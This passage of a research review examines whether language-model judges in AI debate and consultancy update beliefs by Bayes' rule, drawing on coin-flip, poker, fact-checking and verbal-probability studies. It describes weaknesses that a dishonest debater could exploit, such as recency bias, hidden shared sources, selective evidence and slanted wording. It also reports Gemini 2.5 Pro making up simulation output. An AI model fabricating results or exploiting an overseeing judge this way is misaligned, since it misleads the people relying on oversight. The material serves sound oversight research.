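A model can have a high BCC and still update by the wrong amount, because a correlation ignores scale. Suppose four pieces of evidence require updates of +2, +1, −1 and −2, and a judge moves by +1, +0.5, −0.5 and −1. Each update is half as large as it should be, but the BCC is 1. Adding the same constant to every update would not lower the BCC either. The slope in the table measures the error in scale, though not a constant shift, and it was below 0.5 for every model. The best model, the larger Qwen, would move from a probability of 0.50 to 0.74 on evidence that warranted 0.90 by its own likelihoods.

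The priors cannot explain this, because calculating the observed update subtracts them out. The models appear to respond too weakly to the evidence, but some of the effect may come from the measurement. The likelihoods are probabilities of whole sentences, so they reflect how natural the wording is as well as what it means. Noise of this kind flattens a fitted slope. Imran and colleagues found that the slope was lower when the evidence text was less probable, and they suspect this is part of the explanation.

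For a debate judge, the last column is more worrying than the slope. A judge that starts from an even prior and updates too little still picks the right side, but these models moved the wrong way in at least 24% of cases. The measure also checks only whether a model's updates are consistent with its own reading of the evidence, so a model that took barking as evidence that an animal is a cat, and updated accordingly, would score perfectly.

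### Learning from coin flips

Coin flips avoid this problem because the correct likelihoods are known. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave small open models, mostly with 2 to 8 billion parameters, a record of flips and read the token probability of heads on the next flip.

The models had poor priors, all favouring heads before seeing any flips. When the prompt stated what percentage of flips landed heads, base models mostly failed to use this and still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Models trained to follow instructions did only somewhat better. Showing the models actual flips worked better than describing the coin. Three flips improved the estimates considerably, though even a hundred did not make them fully accurate. If debate judges behave similarly, telling a judge that both answers are equally likely may not give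 it an even prior.

To study the updates, Gupta and colleagues used a coin that landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. An exact reasoner who believed the coin never changed would keep two running totals, α for heads and β for tails, and estimate the probability of heads as α/(α + β). The models' estimates fitted better with a discount factor γ that shrinks both totals before each new flip:

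α ← γα + 1 if the flip is heads, and γα otherwise

β ← γβ + 1 if the flip is tails, and γβ otherwise

When γ = 1, every flip counts equally, but when γ is lower, the latest flip's share of the total weight approaches 1 − γ as flips accumulate. The best-fitting γ was 0.91 for the instruction-trained Mistral-7B, which gives the latest flip 9% of the weight, and 0.47 for the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B, which gives it 53%. Under Bayes' rule, the latest of 100 flips of an unchanging coin would carry about 1%.

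Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayes' rule and that most of their errors come from bad priors. This is only partly convincing, because the discount factors show that some of the error comes from how the models accumulate evidence. Some discounting is sensible if a coin might change, as this one did, but a reasoner who gives more than half the weight to the latest flip has hardly accumulated any evidence.

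Forgetting on this scale would favor the debater who speaks last. Suppose two debaters each present one piece of evidence worth 0.85 in log-odds, on opposite sides. A judge that follows Bayes' rule exactly would give each answer a probability of 0.50. A judge that applied Llama's discount of 0.47 to the first piece would give the first speaker's answer a probability of only 0.39. Nobody has shown that the discount applies to arguments as well as coin flips, but experimenters can guard against such an order effect by having each debate judged in both orders.

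### BayesBench and evidence that arrives over several turns

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven instruction-trained models update during a conversation. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the coin task, each model saw 100 flips, one per turn, and predicted the next. The researchers swapped the letters that stood for heads and tails and averaged the results to cancel any preference for either letter. The exact benchmark starts from a uniform prior over the coin's bias, so after 75 heads in 100 flips the probability of heads is 76/102, or about 0.75.

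The models usually updated in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models' predictions stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models' predictions were often too close to 0 or 1. However, the prompt told the models to predict the next flip and reply with a single letter. A larger model may have been better at picking the likelier side, which would look like overconfidence if its token probabilities were read as beliefs.

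Qwen 3B had a separate problem accumulating evidence. The table shows its average error, in percentage points, when the same flips arrived in groups of different sizes.

| Flips per message | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 26.4 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 17.7 | 21.5 | 18.2 |

An exact reasoner would give the same answer in every column. Each question restated the running totals of heads and tails, so the model did not have to remember the flips. Presenting the flips one at a time still produced the largest error. Qwen 3B was the worst case, and the format mattered less in larger models.

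A model can also work out a hidden fact and then fail to use it. In another task, models read a user's film ratings, judged which of four types of viewer the user was, and predicted the user's rating of another film. The table gives the distance between each model's probabilities and the exact ones, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 is no overlap.

| | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
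|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of viewer | 61.4 | 61.9 | 45.4 | 61.3 | 55.8 | 51.4 | 47.3 |
| Next rating | 28.1 | 39.7 | 53.0 | 36.7 | 49.8 | 56.5 | 65.7 |

Larger models were better at recognising the viewer, but their predictions for the next rating were further from the exact probabilities. Some gap was inevitable because the models saw only each type's average ratings, whereas the benchmark used the full distributions. The models' preference for a single best answer may also have contributed. A judge that behaves this way might correctly infer which debater is unreliable without adjusting its verdict accordingly.

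Samanta and colleagues also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers vote on whether they were at fault. The models received the facts either as a neutral sequence or in conversation with a simulated poster. In conversation, they gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault, most clearly before the more damaging facts emerged. Such stories have no exact posterior, but the error consistently favours the person the judge is talking to. Consultancy could encourage a similar error, because the judge can talk with the adviser.

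### An exact calculation with a fixed prior

Filbry and colleagues supplied the prior, which ruled it out as a possible cause of departures from Bayes' rule. In their main test, a model had to identify an invented protein from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt also contained every result so far and the probability distribution of each measurement for each protein. They tested five open models without reasoning, meaning without working through intermediate steps before answering, and three of them again with it.

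Without reasoning, all five models ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true protein than an exact Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. A small example with four proteins and an even prior shows a typical error by Gemma-4-31B.

| Protein | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | 0.643 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Nebulase | 0.357 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
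| The other two | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The exact log-odds of Xylocorein against Nebulase are 3.38. The model without reasoning put the right protein first, but its log-odds were 0.59, so its responsiveness was 0.17. Stronger models often ranked the proteins correctly but gave the leading one too much or too little probability. Weaker models did no better than chance.

With reasoning, the error nearly disappeared, however many experiments the model had seen. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic slips or answers cut off when the model ran out of space. Reasoning also helped in a game of Twenty Questions, where the benchmark used each model's own likelihoods. Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for about ten questions, so some error in accumulating evidence remains in long sequences.

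A harder version of the task had no simple formula for the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified that it needed a simulation, but it could not run one, so it made up the output. In one case, it gave a protein a probability of 0.847 when the exact value was 0.261. When it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and gave 0.266 for the same protein.

This is the strongest evidence that language models can follow Bayes' rule, but it covers only part of a judge's task. The prompt specified every likelihood, so the model had to calculate rather than decide how strong an argument was. It also had nothing to infer from an opponent's choice of evidence. When the models reasoned, they often used thousands of tokens to recheck a correct answer. A developer who needs a verdict on every practice debate may therefore prefer a judge that answers immediately, but models that answered immediately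 failed this test.

### When a judge's prior leaks into its rating of an argument

Debate judges have to assess the strength of arguments for themselves, and their existing beliefs can affect that assessment. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang et al., 2026) asked 15 models to rate how persuasive arguments were on a scale from 1 to 7. Some arguments were unsupported assertions. One model rated the claim that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 a 1 and the claim that it cannot a 6. Human raters gave both a 1, because neither contained any evidence.

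All 15 models rated unsupported assertions higher when they matched the model's beliefs, with average gaps of up to 3.4 points. Telling the models to judge only the rhetoric did not solve the problem. In 88% of the failures the researchers analysed, the model noted that the argument lacked support but still rated it highly.

A model that rates true claims as more persuasive could be tracking the truth, since "persuasive" naturally includes "plausible". To test this explanation, Zahraei and colleagues trained a small model, OLMo-3 7B, on 1,002 documents praising Soriel Anvik, an invented person about whom there was no truth to track. In the most striking cases, the model's rating of the bare claim that he is honest rose from 1 to 6, and its rating of one strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. The average shifts were between about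 1 and 1.7 points.

The same fault appeared when models scored two debaters who gave speeches with identical structures. Gemma-2-9B scored the debater on the true side 2.22 points higher, and OLMo-3 7B scored that debater 0.36 points higher. The models mostly believed the truth on those topics, so their bias helped the honest side, but it would help the dishonest side when the judge's belief was false.

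A judge should use its prior, but only once. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio measures the evidence alone and the prior enters separately. If the judge rates an argument as stronger because it already accepts the conclusion, the prior enters again through the likelihood ratio. Suppose the judge multiplies every likelihood ratio by the prior odds raised to a power k:

judge's log-odds = (1 + k) × prior log-odds + log likelihood ratio

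Suppose a judge gives a false answer a prior of 0.80, or odds of 4:1, and k is 0.5. A bare assertion of that answer has a likelihood ratio of 1:1, so it should leave the probability at 0.80. Instead, the judge's odds become 4 × 2 = 8:1, a probability of 0.89. If the judge receives evidence against the false answer with a ratio of 6:1, Bayes' rule gives that answer a probability of 0.40, but the judge gives it 0.57 and picks it.

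A cautious judge, with low responsiveness, stays near its prior, whereas one that counts its prior twice can become more confident in it just because it is repeated. This double counting might explain why Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly further towards a false belief after a debate in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. The value of k here is only an illustration, since Zahraei and colleagues measured ratings rather than posteriors.

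Some models in their study rejected claims they believed false even when the prompt included an authoritative document supporting them. Gemma-2-9B did so in 90% of cases involving misinformation. This is not clearly an error, because a strong and correct prior can outweigh one document.

### Roughly Bayesian with poor priors, or not Bayesian

If language models are roughly Bayesian with poor priors, as Gupta and colleagues suggest, then debate has a good chance of working, because enough evidence outweighs a bad prior. Most of the updates measured by Imran and colleagues went in the right direction, and larger models did better. But the prompt in the protein test gave the prior, so poor priors cannot explain the failures there of models that answered without reasoning. They also cannot explain why Qwen 3B gave different answers when the same flips were grouped differently.

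A more formal argument against the Bayesian reading concerns the martingale property, which means that a Bayesian reasoner cannot expect its belief to drift in a particular direction. Suppose a Bayesian judge gives guilt a probability of 0.50, and a certain remark occurs in 70% of guilty cases and 30% of innocent ones. The judge expects the remark with probability 0.50. Its probability of guilt would rise to 0.70 if the remark appeared and fall to 0.30 if it didn't, so the average is still 0.50. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language models violated this property on simple statistical problems. Other work cited by Filbry and colleagues suggests that models are Bayesian on average over many orderings of the evidence but not in any one ordering, so a model that judges a debate only once may still depart from Bayes' rule.

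Models that answer without reasoning are better described as not Bayesian. They often update in the right direction, but the size of the update is unreliable even when the prior is known. Part of this evidence no longer applies to newer reasoning models, which can compute simple posteriors almost exactly when given explicit likelihoods. Their probabilities are mostly coherent within one conversation but still incoherent across separate ones, and nobody has shown that reasoning keeps a model's prior from affecting how it assesses an argument. When Zahraei and colleagues asked models to explain their ratings, the bias grew in 40% of conditions. When OLMo-3 judged debates on harmful stereotypes, the true side's advantage rose from 0.36 points to 2.86. Many of the models they tested were small, so the result may not hold for the strongest reasoning models.

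Some models update too little and others too much, so these errors do not consistently favour either debater. Recency bias and the judge's prior beliefs are more dangerous because they do favour one side. Experimenters can balance recency bias by reversing the order of the speakers, but they have no comparable way to reverse what the judge already believes.

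## What judges conclude when part of the argument is missing

The judge in a debate sees only the evidence the debaters choose to show, so it can make no calculation errors and still reach the wrong answer. Critics of debate expect judges to treat that evidence as the whole case. Supporters can answer either that judges allow for missing evidence or that an opposing debater will supply it.

A direct test of this would be simple to design. An experimenter could invent small argument structures with known probabilities, show a language model part of each one, tell it how a debater chose that part, and compare its answer with the naive and strategic posteriors. Half the problems could give the evidence in numbers and half in words. No such test had come to light by October 2026, though one may exist. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) argue for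 a research programme on the weaknesses of human supervisors, and say that the cognitive and social properties of their judgements remain "strikingly under-examined".

The nearest precedent is an experiment with human participants by the research organisation Ought (2020). The experiment put claims about a text at the top of trees at most two levels deep, with subclaims and quotations below them. Each participant saw only one step and estimated how likely the claim was, given the subclaims or quotations directly beneath it, whereas a debate judge usually reads the whole exchange. But the claims concerned real texts, so the likelihoods needed to calculate an exact posterior were unknown.

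The rest of the evidence is indirect. It comes from fact-checking, poker and image games, and it mixes three failures that can produce the same wrong probability:

- *Ignoring selection.* The judge treats evidence picked by an interested party as a random draw. An experimenter can detect this by keeping the visible evidence fixed and changing the disclosure rule.
- *Miscounting dependent evidence.* The judge gives full weight to several items that share a source. The test is to reveal the shared source and see whether the probability moves by the right amount.
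- *Forcing a verdict.* The judge picks a side when the evidence is mixed or too thin to support either. The test is to offer an "undecided" option and see whether the judge uses it.

### Judges that lack the source

A judge may lack evidence even when nobody is hiding it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) studied judges that look for errors in text written by other language models. They used seven public benchmarks and varied only what the judge saw.

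In one case, a user asked what a second-storey addition to a house typically costs. The system found three relevant passages but replied that they did not give the figure, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it quoted the range and flagged the error.

Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, with and without the source. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items that a judge flags and the share of sound items that it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for the missing source.

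These low scores are not evidence of bad reasoning, because no judge can find a contradiction with a passage it has never seen. An exact Bayesian would score little better but, unlike these judges, would stay uncertain. If 30% of fluent answers contradict their source, a judge that has seen only a fluent answer should assign a probability of 0.70 that the answer is sound.

Kumar and colleagues had a system revise its work after reading a judge's comments, and measured how many of the user's constraints the result satisfied. The system satisfied 84% before revising. After comments from a judge that had not seen the instructions, it satisfied 70%, and each further round of comments lowered the figure. It reached 87% when told only to revise, and 90% when given an accurate list of the constraints it had broken. A judge that allowed for its own ignorance would have made few definite complaints,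 so this is the clearest sign that language models do not do so.

The condition was harsh because the judge had not seen the task at all. But in an exploratory version where the judge saw the user's request without the constraints, it lowered performance nearly as much. On question answering, the system again ended below where it started, but on arithmetic the loss could have been due to chance.

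How much of the source a judge saw mattered less than which part it was.

| What the judge saw | Effect |
|---|---|
| The most relevant 11% of the source | Found 98% as many errors as with the full source |
| The source among ten irrelevant documents | Share of errors found fell by 2 to 5 points |
| A plausible but wrong document of the same length | False alarms per error-free answer rose from 12.4 to 20.9 |
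| The source and a correct reference summary | Lost 82% of the precision that the source had added |

The result for the 11% extract is encouraging for debate because it suggests a judge can work well from a small part of the evidence. But the extract consisted of the passages closest to the claims being judged, and nobody stood to gain from what it left out. The reference summary made the judge perform worse, although everything in it was correct. One possible reason is that the judge mistook legitimate differences from the summary for errors. A debater could exploit such a weakness without saying anything false.

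Kumar and colleagues derived 83 predictions from cybernetics, the theory of control and regulation, and wrote them down before running the experiments. They tested 81. The results went in the predicted direction for 50 but met the numerical standard set in advance for only 32, so the measurements are more useful than the theory.

### Evidence chosen by an interested party

In consultancy, the adviser also has a motive to leave out contrary evidence. Khan and colleagues point out that when an adviser shows none, the judge can hardly tell whether none exists or the adviser is hiding it. If every adviser leaves out contrary passages, the absence of such passages is equally likely whichever answer is right, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1:1 and should not change the judge's belief.

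The evidence an adviser shows is weaker than it looks. Suppose an adviser with the right answer can find a convincing quotation in 90% of stories, and an adviser with the wrong answer can find one in 60%. A convincing quotation then has a likelihood ratio of only 3:2, which raises a prior of 0.50 to 0.60. Even a striking quotation is weak evidence if an adviser with the wrong answer could often have found one as convincing.

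An exact judge in this example would side with the adviser whenever the quotation was convincing and against it otherwise. It would accept 90% of the right answers and reject 40% of the wrong ones, so it would be right in 65% of sessions. Poor accuracy in consultancy can therefore come from a lack of information as well as from poor judgement. The model judges in the story experiment scored 54%, but we can't say how much of the shortfall came from poor judgement without knowing how often a wrong answer had convincing quotations to support it.

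Poker lets researchers calculate the exact posterior. An opponent's bets are signals chosen by someone with an interest in what others believe. Ilanyan and Jain (2026), in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, had Llama-3.1-70B play two-player poker and asked what cards it thought the opponent held. They compared 1,084 of its answers with a card-only posterior, which counts the hands that are possible given the visible cards, and a strategy-aware posterior, which also takes account of the opponent's actions. The difference between these two resembles the one between the naive and strategic posteriors in debate.

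The model's beliefs were closer to the card-only posterior by 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.017). Ilanyan and Jain measured this using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 for identical probability distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The gap is unlikely to be chance, but it is very small. It is also hard to interpret by itself, because it cannot exceed the distance between the two posteriors. If the opponent's actions revealed little, even a model that ignored them would show a small gap.

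Llama also did the card calculation poorly, so it did not simply compute the naive posterior and stop there. It gave "trash" hands, the weakest kind, a probability of 17% when the exact figure was 66%, an error of −2.25 in log-odds. Since most hands are bad, this is a case of base-rate neglect, a failure to account for how common something is to begin with.

The judge's updates were three to six times as large as they should have been and had almost no relation to the strength of the evidence, with a correlation of about 0.06. The slope of a line fitted to these updates equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of their spread to the spread of the correct updates. If the inflation applies to the spread, the slope would be between 0.06 × 3 = 0.18 and 0.06 × 6 = 0.36. Such a low slope could be misread as a sign that the judge updates too little, when its updates are too large and often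 unjustified.

This result comes from one 2024 model playing one game, and newer models may do much better. The strategy-aware posterior also depends on an assumption about how the opponent plays, so the model was wrong to reach a different posterior only if it had reason to make the same assumption.

A judge might learn a debater's habits by watching it over several rounds. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examines this kind of learning in games where a model must infer hidden facts, such as the type of strategy its opponent follows. It uses the same correlation between observed and expected updates as the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. In early rounds, the model's internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule substantially better than its stated beliefs did. But the model's updating got worse in later rounds, when a judge would have seen enough to recognise a debater that withholds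 evidence.

More favourable evidence comes from *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), which covers games with a prosecution and a defence condition. Over three rounds, models decided whether to convict. The beliefs of the larger models had a moderate correlation with the Bayesian predictions, but every model departed from Bayes' rule in predictable ways, even when the prompt told it to follow the rule. One of the patterns studied comes from a model by the economist David Grether, which puts separate weights on the prior and the evidence:

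judge's log-odds = α × prior log-odds + β × log likelihood ratio

Under Bayes' rule, α and β both equal 1. When α is 1, β equals responsiveness. An α above 1 means the judge counts its prior more than once.

Neither parameter measures whether a judge allows for selection. A judge that took all the prosecution's evidence at face value could have α = β = 1 when measured against the naive posterior. The models followed particular updating rules when the prompt specified them, changing their beliefs in the predicted direction and by the predicted amount. They could plausibly also apply a disclosure rule if the prompt explained it.

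### A judge that learns how debaters choose

Judges can also learn about selection from examples. In 2026, researchers who repeated the 2018 image game trained some judges on the pixels that players chose rather than on random pixels.

Such training can teach a judge the strategic posterior even if no one tells it the disclosure rule. A well-trained classifier learns how often each answer is correct among examples that look alike to it. If a pattern of pixels comes mostly from players with a false answer, the judge learns to distrust that pattern. In the four-report example, a judge trained on random pairs would learn to answer 0.84, and one trained on a debater's best pairs would learn to answer 0.72. The training has to continue as the players change, because each improvement in the judge gives them a reason to choose different pixels.

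The researchers also added consultancy, which the 2018 experiment lacked, and gave every procedure the same budget for selecting what the judge saw. They varied how hard the players tried by using quantilizers, which rank their options and pick at random from a top fraction of them. A player that picks from the top 1% exploits the judge much harder than one that picks from the top half.

With a judge that did not learn, consultancy became less accurate as the adviser grew more capable, while the accuracy of debate stayed about the same. This supports the claim that an opponent protects a naive judge. But debate did barely better than a method with no players, which showed the judge many random selections of pixels and combined its answers. The researchers concluded that the opponent mostly kept the other player from exploiting the judge, and did little to help the judge solve problems beyond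 its ability.

Debate and consultancy were about equally effective with trained judges. The opponent in a debate seems to have helped because untrained judges did not account for how the evidence had been selected, and it added little once judges had learned to do so.

Opponents may still be necessary in verbal debates, where they can point out a fallacy or supply context. These judges were image classifiers, and a pixel needs no explanation. The training also required the correct answer to every example. Debate is meant for questions whose correct answers nobody can supply, so a developer would have to train the judge on questions that people can check and hope that debaters choose evidence in the same way on questions that people can't.

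### Missing links between pieces of evidence

Sometimes the judge sees every piece of evidence and lacks only the connection between them. Two newspaper articles of the kind described earlier warrant a probability of 0.84 if they rest on independent reports and 0.70 if they repeat the same one. A judge that doesn't know which is true should average the probability of what it saw. Suppose it thinks a shared report is as likely as not:

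- If the claim is true, two favourable articles have probability (0.49 + 0.70)/2 = 0.595.
- If the claim is false, they have probability (0.09 + 0.30)/2 = 0.195.

The posterior is 0.595/0.790 = 0.75. The agreement between the articles is also evidence that they share a source, because copies always agree and independent reports often don't. It raises the probability of a shared source from 0.50 to 0.63. A judge that becomes more confident with each agreeing article should therefore also become more suspicious that the articles share a source. A debater who knows that they do has an incentive not to mention it, so the judge depends on the opponent to disclose it.

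Whether language models use such connections at all is a question that *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) addresses. It compares the way models rank the arguments in a debate with a ranking computed from the debate's structure by a method called QuAD. Every argument begins with the same base score, *b*. The method then works through the graph of supports and attacks:

- An argument with supporters of strength s₁, s₂, … gets 1 − (1 − b)(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…
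- An argument with attackers of strength a₁, a₂, … gets b(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…
- An argument with both gets the average of the two results.

Suppose every argument has a base score of 0.5 and a claim has one supporting argument. The claim's strength is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If a third argument attacks the supporting one, the supporting argument's strength falls to 0.25 and the claim's to 1 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625, even though the claim does not appear in the third argument. A reader has to follow the links between the arguments to see this effect. The order in which people made the arguments does not affect the score.

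The models had strong biases related to the order of the discussion and the structure of the argument. Worked examples or step-by-step reasoning reduced these biases but did not remove them, and larger models also struggled consistently. These models are at least a year old, and current reasoning models may follow links better.

A judge could also match QuAD perfectly and still depart from Bayes' rule, because QuAD can count the same evidence twice. In the example, two supporting arguments raise the claim's score to 0.875 even if one merely repeats the other, unless whoever draws the graph merges them. Because the comparison uses only rankings, it cannot detect a judge that overrates or underrates every argument by the same proportion.

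A separate program could handle some of the structure. Kumar and colleagues built one that links each claim in a text to its evidence in the source, using a small entailment model that checks only whether one statement follows from another. It found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for a language model judge with the same source, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase heavily, its balanced accuracy was 0.522, barely better than guessing. Such a program can show that a claim has no support in the source, but it does not establish whether two supporting passages are independent, which the judge of the newspaper articles needs to know.

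### Picking a side on mixed or insufficient evidence

A judge may also recognise that the evidence is divided and give a one-sided verdict anyway. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested this on AVeriTeC, a fact-checking benchmark with four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough evidence. Xu uses "cherry-pick override" to mean a judge answering "supported" or "refuted" when the correct label is "conflicting evidence".

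Four recent models reduced between 21.3% and 48.0% of the 150 AVeriTeC claims labelled "conflicting" to one side. A three-judge panel that decided by majority did so on 18.7%. On a second set of claims, which Xu constructed as a stress test, the four models' rates ranged from 24.0% to 38.0%, and the models that had done better on AVeriTeC did worse. Xu regards the rates as lower bounds because the prompt had described the "conflicting" label in detail, given three examples of it and told the judges not to reduce such cases to one side.

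The judges could often recognise the conflict when Xu asked them, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence was substantially two-sided. Two judges met the conditions Xu had set in advance for trusting this check. They recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked a side, and reported one in fewer than 12% of the claims on which picking a side was correct. Much of the failure therefore lay in getting from a recognised conflict to the right verdict. However, because the two questions came in separate conversations, this does not show that a judge recognised the conflict while it was deciding.

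Xu treats picking a side on conflicting claims as a failure under complete evidence, since retrieving more would not fix it. Claims labelled "not enough evidence" are closer to partial disclosure, and the judges picked a side on them about as often. On the stress test, three of the four judges did so more often than on conflicting claims. If debate judges behave the same way, a debater with a poor case may be able to win without good evidence, by keeping the other side's evidence out of view and letting the judge guess.

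One explanation that Xu considers, but does not test, is that common training and evaluation methods reward guessing confidently over admitting uncertainty. A guess is sometimes right, while admitting uncertainty scores no better than a wrong answer.

Some of the apparent errors may be defensible. Annotators agreed substantially on AVeriTeC's labels overall, but nobody has reported how well they agreed on "conflicting", and Xu started to check but did not finish. Picking a side when the evidence is mixed can also be consistent with Bayes' rule. For example, if a claim starts at even odds, evidence worth ln 4 for it and ln 2 against it gives it a probability of 0.67.

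Overconfidence is harder to defend. For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia (a shortage of oxygen), the evidence included a general refutation for healthy people and a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. If that figure is a probability, a judge starting from even odds would need evidence 24 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true.

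Debate experiments usually require the judge to choose an answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge had to label each solution "correct" or "incorrect" and give a confidence between 0.50 and 1.00. It could signal complete doubt with a confidence of 0.50, but the macro-F1 score counts only the labels.

Requiring a judge to name a winner turns very small biases into large ones. Suppose the evidence in a debate is balanced and the judge has a constant offset of 0.1 in log-odds towards whichever side speaks first. Its probability for that side is 0.525, and if the judge reports that probability, the error hardly matters. If the judge instead has to name a winner and always names the side it thinks is more likely to be right, the first speaker wins every balanced debate. Sampling the verdict several times and averaging, as Kenton and colleagues did in training, would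 not help if the judge named the same side each time, because the average would be 1 instead of 0.525. Training on such verdicts would reward a debater for making the evidence look balanced whenever the judge was biased towards its side.

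## Evidence stated in numbers and evidence stated in words

Debaters choose how to describe evidence as well as which evidence to show. In the calculations so far, each report came with two probabilities, such as 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. Debaters who argue in prose instead write "likely", "possible" or "strong support", and the judge has to supply the numbers. Critics of debate may expect the side with the worse case to choose phrases that mislead the judge. Supporters can answer that misreadings affect both sides alike, or that an opponent will challenge a slanted phrase. This section relies on studies of probability words and of mock jurors because it has no direct test of how judges respond to the same evidence in numbers and in words.

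### Where wording can cause an error

A judge gets from phrases to a posterior in three steps:

1. Turn each phrase into a probability.
2. Turn the two probabilities for each finding into a likelihood ratio.
3. Combine the likelihood ratios of all the findings with the prior odds.

Suppose a judge starts by giving a claim a probability of 0.50. A debater then presents three independent findings, each "likely" if the claim is true and "unlikely" if it is false.

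| Reading of "likely" and "unlikely" | Likelihood ratio of one finding | Likelihood ratio of all three | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 0.77 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 2.3 | 12.7 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 4.0 | 64.0 | 0.98 |

All three readings are reasonable, and none involves an arithmetic mistake. They all favour the claim, but they can lead to different verdicts once the opponent replies. If the reply is one finding with a likelihood ratio of 10:1 against the claim, the posteriors become 0.25, 0.56 and 0.86.

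A judge that doesn't know which reading the debater intended can average the probability of the evidence across the readings, as it would with an unknown disclosure rule. If the three readings are equally likely and the debater uses the words consistently, the posterior before the opponent replies is 0.92, close to the middle row. Ambiguity therefore causes little error here if the judge accounts for it. A judge that assumes a wrong reading does worse, because it repeats the same error for all three findings.

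### How models and people read probability words

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of eleven phrases, ten times per phrase. The models ranged from Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5. The phrases appeared alone, without a statement that a model could believe or doubt. The researchers compared the models' numbers with human averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled in 1990 from 20 earlier studies.

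On average, the models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which models rated at about 51 and people at about 37. The numbers also varied most between models for this word.

The gap at "possible" partly reflects the choice of human benchmark. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) pooled six studies and found an average of 43%, with individual sample averages from 37% to 62%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which "possible" covered probabilities from 17% to 89%. A model that answers 51% is well within both human ranges.

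Models gave higher numbers than people to both positive phrases such as "likely" and negative ones such as "unlikely". The excess was about two points larger for negative phrases, but this difference could be due to chance. Suppose people read "likely" as 0.70 and "unlikely" as 0.15, and a model acting as judge reads each five points higher. The likelihood ratio of a finding then falls from 4.7 to 3.75, and the posterior after three findings falls from 0.99 to 0.98. Findings against the claim lose the same amount of weight, so this error favours neither debater.

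Differences between groups of people have a much larger effect. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked 924 people what the writers of American intelligence reports meant by such phrases. They also asked most of the participants how they read the phrases without any context. They compare their results with an earlier study by Budescu and colleagues that used sentences from climate reports. The last column below applies each group's average readings to the example with three findings.

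| Group | "Likely" | "Unlikely" | Posterior after three findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu and colleagues, climate reports | 54% | 44% | 0.65 |
| Wintle and colleagues, intelligence reports | 73% | 29% | 0.94 |
| Wintle and colleagues, no context | 75% | 22% | 0.98 |
| Andreadis and colleagues, pooled health studies | 71.9% | 17.7% | 0.99 |

The problem also affects experts. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less when it described an avalanche. This may be because forecasters regard even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche as high. Official definitions also differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% for NATO. Readers may also ignore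 such definitions. The European Commission defines "rare" side effects as those with a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%, but participants in the studies that Andreadis and colleagues pooled took the word to mean 10% on average.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes reviews in which each person used words such as "likely" fairly consistently, but people differed widely in what they meant by them. If that holds for a debater and a judge, the judge could learn over several debates what a particular debater means by "likely", but within a single debate it would tend to misread the word in the same direction each time.

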